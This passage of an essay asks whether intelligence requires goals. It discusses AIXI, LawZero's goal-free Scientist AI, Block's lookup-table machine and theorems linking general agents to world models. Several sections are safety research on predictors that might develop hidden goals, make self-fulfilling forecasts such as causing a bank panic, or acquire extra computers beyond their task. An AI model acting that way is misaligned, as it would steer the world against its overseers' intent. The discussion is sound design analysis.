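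The contrast between predicting and steering is real, with two qualifications. Two forecasters converge only on questions that their evidence bears on, and only if neither ruled out the truth at the start. Good steerers also have a lot in common, even when their destinations differ. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, an instructor can teach someone to drive without knowing where they will want to go.

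### The split inside AIXI

AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer could run, separates prediction from goals completely. The full formula looks many steps ahead, but a version that looks one step ahead is enough to show the structure:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \sum_e M(e \mid h, a)\, r(e).$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is a possible action and $e$ is what might happen next. $M$ is the probability that Solomonoff's method assigns to $e$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $r$ is the reward that comes with $e$. AIXI picks the action with the highest expected reward.

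Suppose AIXI has a left button and a right button, and only two programs still fit the history. The left button rings a bell in the first program, which is 10 bits long, and lights a lamp in the second, which is 11 bits long. The right button lights the lamp in both. The shorter program has twice the weight, so $M$ gives a 2/3 chance of a bell and a 1/3 chance of the lamp after "left", and certainty of the lamp after "right". With this same $M$, AIXI presses left if bells earn a reward of 1 and lamps earn nothing, and presses right if only lamps earn a reward.

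If we deleted $r$ and the instruction to maximise but kept $M$, the system could still predict what would happen if someone pressed the left button. It would be like Hawkins's map, which doesn't specify a destination.

The formula keeps prediction and goals apart, but in the example the goal still affects which evidence the predictor gets. An AIXI that earns rewards for bells presses the left button and immediately learns what it does. An AIXI that earns rewards for lamps is certain to get one by pressing right, so it never has a reason to try the left button.

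### Whether good prediction needs steering

Describing something in two parts doesn't show that it has two parts. We can describe any rectangle by its length and width, but we can't remove the length and keep the width. Describing something with a utility function also doesn't show that it has goals in any interesting sense. We could describe a pocket calculator as a device that gives correct sums a utility of 1 and incorrect sums a utility of 0, but it would still have no preference about what anyone did with the answers.

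Yudkowsky and Soares accept that real AI systems may have no separate modules for prediction and steering, and they doubt that anyone can build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts. They argue that good predictions take work. To predict part of the physical world, a system may need to develop a theory, then design and run an experiment. While building the apparatus, it may find that it needs stronger magnets and have to change its plans. Even thinking requires strategy, because a thinker has to choose which thoughts to have and in what order.

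Learning about causes seems to strengthen their case. Suppose 10% of people who take a vitamin pill fall ill, compared with 20% of people who don't. The pill may halve the risk, or healthier people may be more likely to take pills. Both explanations fit the records. Assigning the pill by coin toss would help tell them apart, but that requires acting on the world as well as observing it.

However, the predictor does not have to run the experiments itself. Johannes Kepler worked out the shapes of the planets' orbits largely from Tycho Brahe's measurements. A system that reads the results of a million medical trials can learn a great deal about causes without running any. People or other machines can supply the experimental data it needs, but it will have to wait for them, and they may never run the experiment that would have helped it most.

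The point about choosing thoughts is harder to answer by handing the choice to someone else. A program that has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 must decide which numbers to try. In a sense it is steering its own calculation, but it can do this without preferring any state of the outside world. Its steering may not stay within the calculation, though. More computers would help with larger numbers, just as stronger magnets would help with the experiment, so a system that searched widely enough for ways to get right answers might include "obtain more computers" among them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore make a good case that prediction needs some steering, but a weaker one that it needs the kind people worry about. Whether it does depends on how widely the system searches for means.

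### The Scientist AI

The most detailed attempt to separate understanding from goals is the Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the research plan, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to carry it out. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio said that people cannot separate their desires from their understanding, but that machines might be able to. He bases the design on a theoretical scientist who tries to understand the data and plans no experiments.

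*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, LawZero, March 2026) describes agency as a combination of affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions available to a system, and goal-directedness is its capacity to prefer some outcomes in its environment to others. The paper defines intelligence as the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge, including learning, memory and reasoning. This is much closer to information synthesis than to Legg and Hutter's definition, under which it would be harder even to state the aim of high intelligence without goals.

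All three come in degrees. The table gives rough ratings for some examples, several of which come from the two papers.

| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen scale | Displays a weight | None | None |
| Chess-playing robot | Moves pieces | Strong, for winning | Narrow |
| Person with total paralysis | None | Strong | High |
| Scientist AI, as planned | Reports probabilities | None | High |

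Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (ways to act on the world) to cause the kind of disaster they fear, so removing any one of them should be enough to prevent it. They try to remove goal-directedness and most of the affordances, in case one attempt fails.

Bengio and colleagues test for goal-directedness by checking whether a system favors one outcome over another, all else being equal. Suppose the sky is blue 80% of the time and grey 20% of the time. A program that learns under the logarithmic scoring rule will report an 80% chance of blue. If its developers count its score on grey days twice, it will instead report 67%, because $0.8 \ln q + 0.4 \ln(1-q)$ is highest when $q$ is two thirds. Bengio and colleagues would say this program has a preference. That preference is far weaker than wanting to take over a laboratory, but it shows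 how a choice in training can bias a prediction.

In the 2025 plan, the Scientist AI has a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over them. Written as a formula, the probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$, given data $D$, is

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, T).$$

A theory gets more weight if it fits the data and can be stated briefly, as in Solomonoff induction. If two theories are equally likely, and one gives a drug a 90% chance of working while the other gives it 10%, the answer is 50%. Since this weighted average gives one correct probability for each question, the system should have no room to choose an answer based on the effects it would have.

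Fornasiere and colleagues divide the work slightly differently, between a generator that suggests hypotheses, arguments and lines of thought, and an estimator that judges how probable they are. Only the estimator has to be neutral. This might work because suggestions can be easier to check than to find. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes a search, but a single multiplication will confirm that 83 and 97 are correct, even if whoever suggested them was dishonest, biased or merely lucky.

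This is LawZero's reply to the point about choosing thoughts, since the generator chooses them but does not decide the final answer. The reply works well for problems whose answers are easy to check, but is less convincing for questions such as whether a new policy will cut emissions. There, a generator could mislead the estimator without saying anything false, by leaving out the considerations on one side. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) partly deals with this by treating the generator, which it calls the Explainer, as part of the predictor, so that training penalises inaccurate answers after the explanations as well as before.

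### Learning from what people write

A language model learns from text that people wrote for purposes such as persuading, entertaining or selling. By learning to continue such text, it may also learn to imitate the writers' goals. LawZero's remedy is to rewrite the training data so that each doubtful claim becomes a statement about who made it, which Fornasiere and colleagues call contextualization. For example, the false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes the true statement "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth." The system then has to explain why Ptolemy wrote this, and one possible explanation is that the claim is true.

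If someone flooded the internet with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, a model trained on those pages in the ordinary way might repeat the claim. With contextualization, the pages would mostly be evidence about the people who wrote them. Such a campaign is about as likely on a round Earth as on a flat one, so it should hardly change the estimated probability that the Earth is flat.

Bengio and colleagues then plan to ask the system whether a claim is true, rather than what a person would say about it. The system will rarely have seen confirmed answers to such questions outside mathematics, measurement and a few other areas, so they require it to consider "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever someone has claimed X. They hope that what it learns about truth from confirmed facts will carry over to unconfirmed claims, because language uses the same words for both.

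The system might come to treat "X is true" as meaning something close to it, such as "most experts would accept X", and this error would be hard to notice. When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio mentioned this drift in meaning. He had arguments that it would not happen but could not completely rule it out.

### Who runs the experiments

Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Scientist AI will not seek evidence. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, it averages them rather than testing which is right. In the drug example, it would keep answering 50% until someone supplied new data.

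It could still help choose the experiment. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 plan includes a generator that favors experiments with high expected information gain, the amount by which the result should reduce uncertainty about the theories. A trial of the drug on one patient would give about 0.53 bits, because the two theories predict very different results. If they had predicted success rates of 60% and 50%, the same trial would give only about 0.007 bits. People would decide which experiments to run, and another copy of the system would check the proposals for danger.

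The 2026 paper allows more activity. An outer program, the scaffold, may search databases, run simulations and call other tools according to rules that people can inspect, but only to improve the answer to the current question. Any part that learns to choose tools must learn from the accuracy of answers, not from effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues admit that their arguments would no longer apply if developers trained the predictor itself through interaction and feedback.

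The design moves the planning to people and to software that people can read, so it doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that good prediction takes planning. Nobody has yet tested whether the result can keep up with a system that orders its own magnets.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor that pursues only accuracy can still do harm. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if a trusted forecaster announces a 10% risk. If she announces 98%, depositors panic and the chance of failure rises to 98%. Either forecast would be correct once announced. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the expected score is −0.33 for announcing 10% and −0.10 for announcing 98%. Higher scores are better, so a forecaster who cared only about her score would announce 98%, and the bank would very likely fail.

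Bengio and colleagues worry that an AI that maximises its long-term accuracy could do so by making the world more predictable. To keep accuracy from becoming a goal that the system pursues in the world, they want training to fit the system to a fixed set of data, without regard to what its answers later cause. Fornasiere and colleagues call this property consequence invariance. It rules out ordinary reinforcement learning, where rewards depend on what a system's actions cause.

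Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time, where published forecasts affect which way it goes. A predictor trying to bring the marker to position 5 would push it right from anywhere below 5 and left from anywhere above. With left and right swapped, the same predictor would steer towards −5. If a predictor has to treat the two directions alike, it can't pull the marker towards 5 without pulling it equally towards −5. Bengio and colleagues point out that it could still steer towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 where it is. They require only the training process to treat the two directions alike, not the predictor itself, since a half-trained predictor will break the symmetry simply by making mistakes.

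In the bank example, developers would train the estimator on hypothetical questions, such as what the chance of failure would be if the announced forecast were 10%, or if it were 98%. The correct answers are 10% and 98%, and training doesn't push the estimator toward either announcement. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

Someone must still decide which forecast to announce. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to the consequences, such as by picking the least committal forecast about the future, which here would presumably be 10%. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold and allow it to prefer the forecast with the lower risk of harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a paper on forecasts that affect their own outcomes, also assigns this choice to the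 scaffold, not the predictor. The system as a whole therefore has a goal again, though in a place where people can read and debate it.

### Whether a goal could appear by accident

Bengio often compares the Scientist AI to the laws of physics, which allow us to predict where a planet or a falling apple will go but have no preference about it. A good simulator of those laws would show that prediction without preference is possible. But people program a simulator with laws they already know, while the Scientist AI would have to find its theories through training, which risks producing a predictor with a hidden goal.

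Bengio uses the game of Go to argue that a predictor is extremely unlikely to end up, by chance, pursuing a difficult goal that people are trying to prevent. If only about one move in a hundred is good, and a player needs about a hundred good moves to win, the chance of winning by playing at random is $0.01^{100}$, or $10^{-200}$. Pursuing a difficult goal against opposition also takes many well-chosen steps, so predictors that do it should be a tiny fraction of all possible predictors.

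The 2026 paper turns this into a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C \times R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

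To suggest how small $R$ could be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages for danger. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require the predictor to let through 100 harmful messages to each. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make all 10,000.

The paper presents this figure as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. In a neural network they often wouldn't be, because the same parameters produce every answer. A predictor that had learned to underestimate one kind of manipulation might pass most of the 10,000 messages for that reason alone. If one predictor in a million had such a fault, $R$ would be at least one in a million, which is small but far larger than the paper's figure.

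$C$ is the more important term because training can find networks that are extremely rare among random ones. It finds networks that play Go well, for example, because it rewards winning. Consequence invariance removes any direct reward for steering the world. But if planning helps a system predict, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, training will reward planning indirectly, and it is unclear how far that planning would stay confined to the question at hand. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate $C$ or $R$ in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute a claim that $R$ is small, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

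### What LawZero has built so far

The case for the Scientist AI is still mostly theoretical. The 2025 paper cites experiments in which neural networks learned to generate causal theories, but the experiments covered narrow subjects and used networks much smaller than the leading AI models. The 2026 paper sets out what contextualization must achieve but does not give a finished method, and it leaves testing several key assumptions to future work.

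In July, Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff and had not decided what its final product would be. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that companies could add to existing models to block harmful actions. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components on a larger scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as one that LawZero was building.

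A successful guardrail would be useful, but it would be weak evidence that deep understanding can exist without goals. A guardrail adapted from an ordinary language model would inherit whatever that model had learned from imitating people. To show that understanding doesn't require goals, LawZero would need to train a predictor by its own method, find that it performs about as well as the best conventional models, and then look hard for signs of steering.

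### Ability without an aim

Even if LawZero succeeds, some people will deny that the result is intelligent. People could disagree in the same way about the child who solves pattern puzzles without any interest in them. She presumably has some aim, such as finishing the test, so she is not an example of intelligence without goals. But that aim doesn't make her clever, and a classmate who badly wants to do well may get half as many answers right. If she tries less hard because she is bored, we would say that the test underestimated her intelligence, not that boredom had reduced it.

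Legg and Hutter set aside intelligence without goals because it would have no observable consequences. This confuses having an ability with using it, since an ability can exist while nobody is testing it. The person with total paralysis can't act on the world at all. But if doctors fitted a device that let her answer questions, and she answered them brilliantly, we would say they had discovered her intelligence, not created it. She has goals and the Scientist AI is supposed to have none, but the same point about observation applies to it.

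Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, takes the opposite view. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that having a goal is the essence of intelligence and that a system without one merely behaves. He approved of the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He did not accept that predicting the next word gives a language model the right kind of goal, because the prediction doesn't change the world.

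This needs no refuting if it only describes how Sutton uses the word. But he also gave a more substantive reason: without a goal, nothing makes one response better than another, so a system can't learn from experience what it should do. This is true of actions but not of predictions. Someone who carries an umbrella can't find out whether she was right without knowing how much she minds getting wet, whereas a forecaster who gave rain a 70% chance can learn from the weather alone.

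Sutton complained that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and Bengio's contextualization is an attempt to fix almost exactly that fault. Sutton would give the system goals and let it learn from the results of its actions, while Bengio would prevent the results of its answers from ever influencing its training. If Bengio's approach worked, the Scientist AI could give good answers to questions such as which drug to test next, though Sutton could still decline to call it intelligent.

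## Whether goals can be achieved without synthesising information

The trader from the opening example may have made a fortune without combining much information, if a few simple habits happened to suit that market. Many simple devices also reach their goals by something like habit, so achieving a goal doesn't always require synthesis. Whether synthesis is required seems to depend on how wide a range of goals and settings a system can handle.

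### Thermostats, mazes and chess

A thermostat keeps a room at about 20 degrees by switching the heating on when its sensor reads below 19 and off when it reads above 21. The only information it combines is this reading and the two thresholds. The engineer who designed it knew that heaters warm rooms, but the thermostat has no way to represent this. If an electrician connected it to an air conditioner by mistake, it would cool the room whenever the room was cold.

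*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a forum post on when effective behaviour implies a particular inner structure, gives a similar example. In a maze without loops, anyone who keeps following the left-hand wall will reach the end without a map or any memory of the route. The rule works because none of the mazes has loops. In a maze with loops, a walker who starts beside a detached block of wall may circle it forever.

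A chess engine also succeeds in only one setting, but it combines a lot of information to do so. A conventional engine works out which positions could follow from each move, estimates how good they are and chooses accordingly. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are $30^4 = 810{,}000$ ways the next four moves could go. The engine has a world model, but it covers only the chessboard. A system that succeeds in only one setting may therefore be able to manage without much synthesis, but it may still synthesise a lot of information.

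### Bacteria and natural selection

In discussing how to test animals, Legg and Hutter warn that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, comes close to accepting this conclusion. He defines intelligence in biology as the ability to survive, counts every living thing as intelligent, and says that inflexibility does not make reflexes and instincts less intelligent.

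A bacterium does combine a little information. *E. coli* swims in straight runs and turns in a random direction between them. If there is more food around it than there was a few seconds ago, it waits longer before turning, so on average it moves towards the food. This takes two measurements and a comparison, which is slightly more than a thermostat needs.

Bacteria owe much of their success to their numbers. Suppose one bacterium in a billion has a mutation that protects it from an antibiotic. In a population of ten billion, about ten will survive treatment, and if they divide every half hour, their descendants can restore the population in about 15 hours. The population survives without any bacterium working out anything about the antibiotic.

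Over much longer periods, natural selection has produced eyes and wings without anyone or anything representing the design in advance. Even so, there is a sense in which it combines information. Suppose 10% of the hares in a snowy region grow a white winter coat, and 60% of them survive the winter, compared with 30% of brown hares. By spring, the share of white hares is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 18\%.$$

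A forecaster who gave a hypothesis a 10% chance, and then saw evidence twice as likely if the hypothesis were true as if it were false, would do the same calculation and also get 18%. After ten such winters, ignoring the complications of inheritance, about 99% of the hares would be white. Evidence about past winters would have accumulated in the population's genes without any individual hare accumulating it.

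But the genes don't encode what would happen if the snow came a month late. If it did, white hares would stand out against the brown ground, and the population would adapt only after foxes had eaten many of them. Natural selection combines information in the weak sense of keeping a record of what worked. It has no world model that could predict the results of something new, which is partly why it needs so many trials.

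Bruiger suggests that when conditions are stable, natural selection favours automatic behaviour suited to one setting, because it is reliable and brains require a lot of resources. Unstable conditions would favour general intelligence. If that is right, organisms tend to evolve the ability to work things out when fixed habits are no longer enough.

### The machine that looks up its answers

A thermostat has only one task, and it is harder to imagine a system that could talk sensibly about any subject without combining information. The philosopher Ned Block described one in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He wanted to refute the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than somebody else.

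Block starts from all the conversations that two people could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so fast. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types its fourth, and so on for an hour.

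This machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it made would be one a programmer had thought of. Block argued that the same method could in principle control a robot, with a stored response to every possible series of sights and sounds.

The machine would have to be absurdly large. Block allowed 100 sentences for the hour and made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words. This gives $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, while the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Block also described a smaller version, a branching tree with only one reply to each thing the judge could say. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, the tree still has $10^{750}$ branches.

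In a supplement to *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) calculated how long a test such a machine could pass. He assumed that speech carries about 17 bits per second, so each extra second of conversation multiplies the storage needed by about 100,000. A machine as large as the universe, storing one bit in the smallest volume that physicists consider meaningful, could pass a test of about 37 seconds. Allowing for the time that signals take to cross the machine reduces this to about 27 seconds. A machine a mile in radius with more realistic storage could pass a test of less than six seconds.

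Block had already replied that the machine only needs to be logically possible. If "intelligence" means the capacity to reply sensibly, then nothing, however large, could have that capacity without being intelligent. His reply is a good answer to a claim about what the word means, but it gives no reason to suspect that any real machine that converses well is a lookup table.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* points out that any successful way of choosing actions has a lookup-table version, and that one can exclude these tables by limiting the length of the description. A table that covers every possible series of 100 yes-or-no observations needs about $10^{30}$ rows. A table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have about $10^{20}$ entries, while the long multiplication method that children learn fits on a page. A program small enough to exist must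 use the same instructions for many cases, and it can only do so well if it exploits what those cases have in common.

The definition could therefore also require an intelligent system to avoid this explosion in size. Block replied that this requirement would concede his point, because the definition would then depend partly on how the system works inside.

### What the intuition rests on

Most people who hear about Block's machine agree that it isn't intelligent. Block explains this with the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, playing white in one game and black in the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so he appears to play brilliantly without having to understand chess. Block says a performance is misleading to the extent that it merely echoes someone else's intelligence.

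In a footnote, however, Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had come into existence through a cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy, so copying is not what makes it unintelligent. He thinks the intuition that it is unintelligent comes from how simple its information processing is, since it only has to match one series of sentences with another.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) objects that people focus on the trivial act of looking up a reply and forget the table. If scientists had a program that accurately modelled a human mind, a computer could in principle convert it automatically into a table, much as programmers store results in advance to save time later. McDermott argues that if we credited the original program with mental states, we should credit the table with them too.

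He is right that such a table would contain the results of a great deal of synthesis, but that synthesis would have happened earlier, while the computer was creating the table or Block's programmers were thinking up replies. Similarly, someone who looks up a logarithm in a printed table gets the right answer because somebody else once calculated it. During the conversation, Block's machine combines only the information it needs to find its place in the table. If the table came about by accident, nobody would have done the earlier synthesis either.

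Legg and Hutter reply to Block that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic lookup table. An agent that scores high on their measure can solve problems in a huge range of environments, which is what matters to them. They take the same view of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man follows rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language. They regard understanding as irrelevant in practice if it makes no difference to performance, and if it does, their measure partly captures it.

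This reply is convincing if the aim is to predict what a system can do. A person who negotiates against a lookup table containing the best response to every offer will do just as badly as against a thinking opponent. The reply works less well as an account of what people ordinarily mean by "intelligent", since most people care how a system produces its answers. Block's machine shows that good outcomes do not logically guarantee that a system synthesises information when it acts.

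Success at achieving goals is still better evidence of synthesising information than Block's example may suggest, because lookup tables are practical only where there are few enough cases. Chess programs, for instance, can play endings with up to seven pieces perfectly by consulting tables that other programs calculated in advance. When a system of realistic size succeeds over a very wide range of cases, something in it is almost certainly combining information.

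### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks that real AI systems also succeed without intelligence, and he describes AI as a form of agency without it. One of his examples is a dishwasher. Engineers built a closed box in which jets of hot water can clean plates, instead of a machine that washes them as a person would. Floridi calls this enveloping, and he argues that AI often succeeds because people have adapted the surroundings to suit the machine. He also argues that language models produce text from statistical patterns without understanding what it means. They can still be agents by his definition, which requires only that an agent interact with its surroundings, act with some independence and adapt.

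Enveloping explains the dishwasher well, but it explains less when nobody has prepared the machine's surroundings. An AI agent that repairs unfamiliar software has to read the code, form an idea of what is wrong, test it, and drop the idea if the test contradicts it. The agent is synthesising information, whether or not it understands the code in some fuller sense. Learning from statistical patterns does not rule out synthesis, since weather forecasters learn from them too. Floridi also requires an agent to adapt, which takes some synthesis unless the adaptation is as blind as natural selection.

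Floridi can reply that by "intelligence" he means something more, such as grasping what words mean, and AI may well lack that. But then his thesis doesn't show that AI systems achieve goals without synthesising information.

Bruiger is stricter than Floridi and would not even call today's AI systems agents, because they don't maintain themselves as organisms do. He says a tool has only the intelligence of whoever designed or uses it. This is plausible for Block's machine, whose programmers wrote every reply, but less so for a program that solves problems its designers could not. Block wrote that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as people's intelligence is their own even though their parents helped to produce it.

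### Whether a good regulator must be a model

None of this proves that broad success requires a world model. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made an early attempt at a proof in 1970. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) states their good regulator theorem as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that controls something else, as a thermostat controls the temperature of a room.

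In the theorem, a regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$. Suppose the weather is equally likely to be cold or mild, and a heater can run on high or low.

| | Heater on high | Heater on low |
|---|---|---|
| Cold weather | 20 degrees | 10 degrees |
| Mild weather | 30 degrees | 20 degrees |

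A regulator that chooses "high" in cold weather and "low" in mild weather keeps the room at 20 degrees, so the entropy of the room's temperature is zero. A regulator that chooses by tossing a coin gets 20 degrees half the time, 10 degrees a quarter of the time and 30 degrees a quarter of the time, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. The first regulator is a "model" of the weather in the sense that its settings correspond to the weather.

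But this is a very weak sense of "model". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, the regulator must follow a fixed rule without randomness. That rule could be to do the same thing in every situation. If a room is so well insulated that it stays at 20 degrees with the heater off, a regulator that is always off is perfect. By the theorem's standard, that regulator is also a model of the weather, even though nobody could learn anything about the weather from it.

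### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about world models, which they define as sets of approximately correct probabilities for what will happen next after each action in each situation. This definition is more specific than common usage. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people have used the term for anything from video generators to learned simulators.

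The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in and has at least two possible actions. It can eventually get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of where each action leads from a given state never change. The agent is a fixed rule that chooses an action based on its goal and on what has happened so far.

A goal can consist of several steps in order, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, and can include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The number of steps is the goal's depth, $n$. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent, so if $\delta = 0.1$ it must succeed at least 90% as often.

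Under these assumptions, someone who can only watch the agent's choices can estimate each probability $P$ in the environment. The estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an event with a 50% chance and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.75 points at depth 10,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must have a good model if it can handle deep enough goals. At depth 10,001, the error in its model is at most about 2.2 points.

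We can extract the model by giving the agent goals that force it to choose between two bets. Suppose a robot can sometimes push open a sticky door, and we want to know how often. We give it the goal of pushing the door ten times, with the door closed before each push, and either raising its left arm first and getting at most $r$ openings, or raising its right arm first and getting more than $r$. If each push has a 70% chance of working, the chances of winning each bet are as follows.

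| $r$ | At most $r$ openings | More than $r$ openings | Arm that a perfect agent raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The robot switches arms at $r = 7$, which suggests that the door opens about seven times in ten. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. Repeating the procedure for every action and situation produces the whole model, without anyone looking inside the agent.

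Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents did not meet the theorem's assumptions, because each failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### Which agents escape

Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action do not need a world model. If such an agent wants to ring a bell, it only has to know which of two buttons is more likely to work. It will make the same choice whether the chances are 60% and 50% or 90% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can put even rough limits on the individual probabilities by observing a perfect agent of this kind. Thermostats do not need a world model either, since they cannot take on new goals, let alone ones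 that take many steps.

Even a very capable agent may be ignorant of rare events. If an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, and again $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the possible error is almost five times the event's probability, so the agent could succeed while treating the event as impossible. Similarly, a trader could do well for years without knowing how likely a once-in-a-century crash is.

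*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original proof to agents that choose at random and to agents that see only part of their environment, provided that the agent succeeds more than half as often as the best possible one. The result holds even when every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to what really happens. An agent can therefore achieve a goal without realising it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could achieve them perfectly without knowing the world behind its observations.

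Cifuentes also notes that after the first choice, the agent can wander at random, because the goals have no deadline and it will reach the right place eventually. The agent only has to reason about which bet to take. This limits the theorem, because the goal about the sticky door is very close to a quiz question about the door, and it is not very surprising that an agent that does well at all such goals must know the answers. Somebody who cooks, drives and runs a business well has not necessarily passed this test. Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of tasks would also be enough, but their proof doesn't establish which everyday tasks would be.

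The theorem would also apply to a lookup table like Block's machine, if the table met the theorem's conditions. One could recover an accurate model by questioning the table in the same way, even though the table does no reasoning. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result shows that a model is present in the agent's choices, but not whether the agent uses it to plan. The theorem therefore establishes that a sufficiently general agent must contain a lot of information about its world. The further conclusion that the agent must *combine* that information rests on the fact that such a table would be impossibly large.

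These arguments make a good case, but don't prove, that broad success over many steps requires synthesis, while narrow success may require hardly any. A handful of good habits could explain the trader's success in a single market, but they would be a much less believable explanation if the trader had also turned around a failing hospital and then won an election in a foreign country. Achieving goals seems to depend on synthesis more than synthesis depends on achieving goals. LawZero has a plausible design for a system that understands the world without pursuing goals, but nobody has one for a system that achieves nearly any goal without understanding the world.

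## How far knowing and achieving come apart in people and in AI systems

Everyone has some ability to draw conclusions and some ability to achieve goals, but how closely the two are related in people has to be measured. Psychologists do this with a correlation, written $r$, which is 0 if scores on two tests are unrelated and 1 if scores on one follow exactly from scores on the other. Its square is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for, so at a correlation of 0.5, that share is 25%. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, this correlation also means that a third of the people who are above average on one test are below average on the other.

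### Intelligence tests and tests of rational thinking

In *What intelligence tests miss*, the psychologists Stanovich and West (2014) argue that intelligence tests leave out much of what makes a good thinker, namely epistemic and instrumental rationality. One of their questions is how likely someone is to have a virus after testing positive for it. The virus infects 1 person in 1,000, and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 50 healthy people and one infected person will test positive, so someone with a positive result has only about a 2% chance of being infected, though the most common answer is 95%.

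Stanovich and West report that performance on reasoning tasks of this sort correlates with intelligence at roughly 0.20 to 0.35, which accounts for 4% to 12% of the variation. Myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence by how well it suits one's own opinions, was almost unrelated to intelligence among university students. These figures probably understate the connection, because a single puzzle is a rough measure and students differ less in intelligence than the public does. Stanovich and West reply that large discrepancies would still be possible after correcting for both problems.

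They and their colleague Maggie Toplak later combined 20 tests into one that takes up to three hours. Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on The Rationality Quotient* (2017), a reader's summary of their book, describes trials with 350 paid volunteers in a laboratory and 397 people online. Total scores correlated with cognitive ability at 0.69. Scores on a shorter form, which 372 students took, correlated at 0.50.

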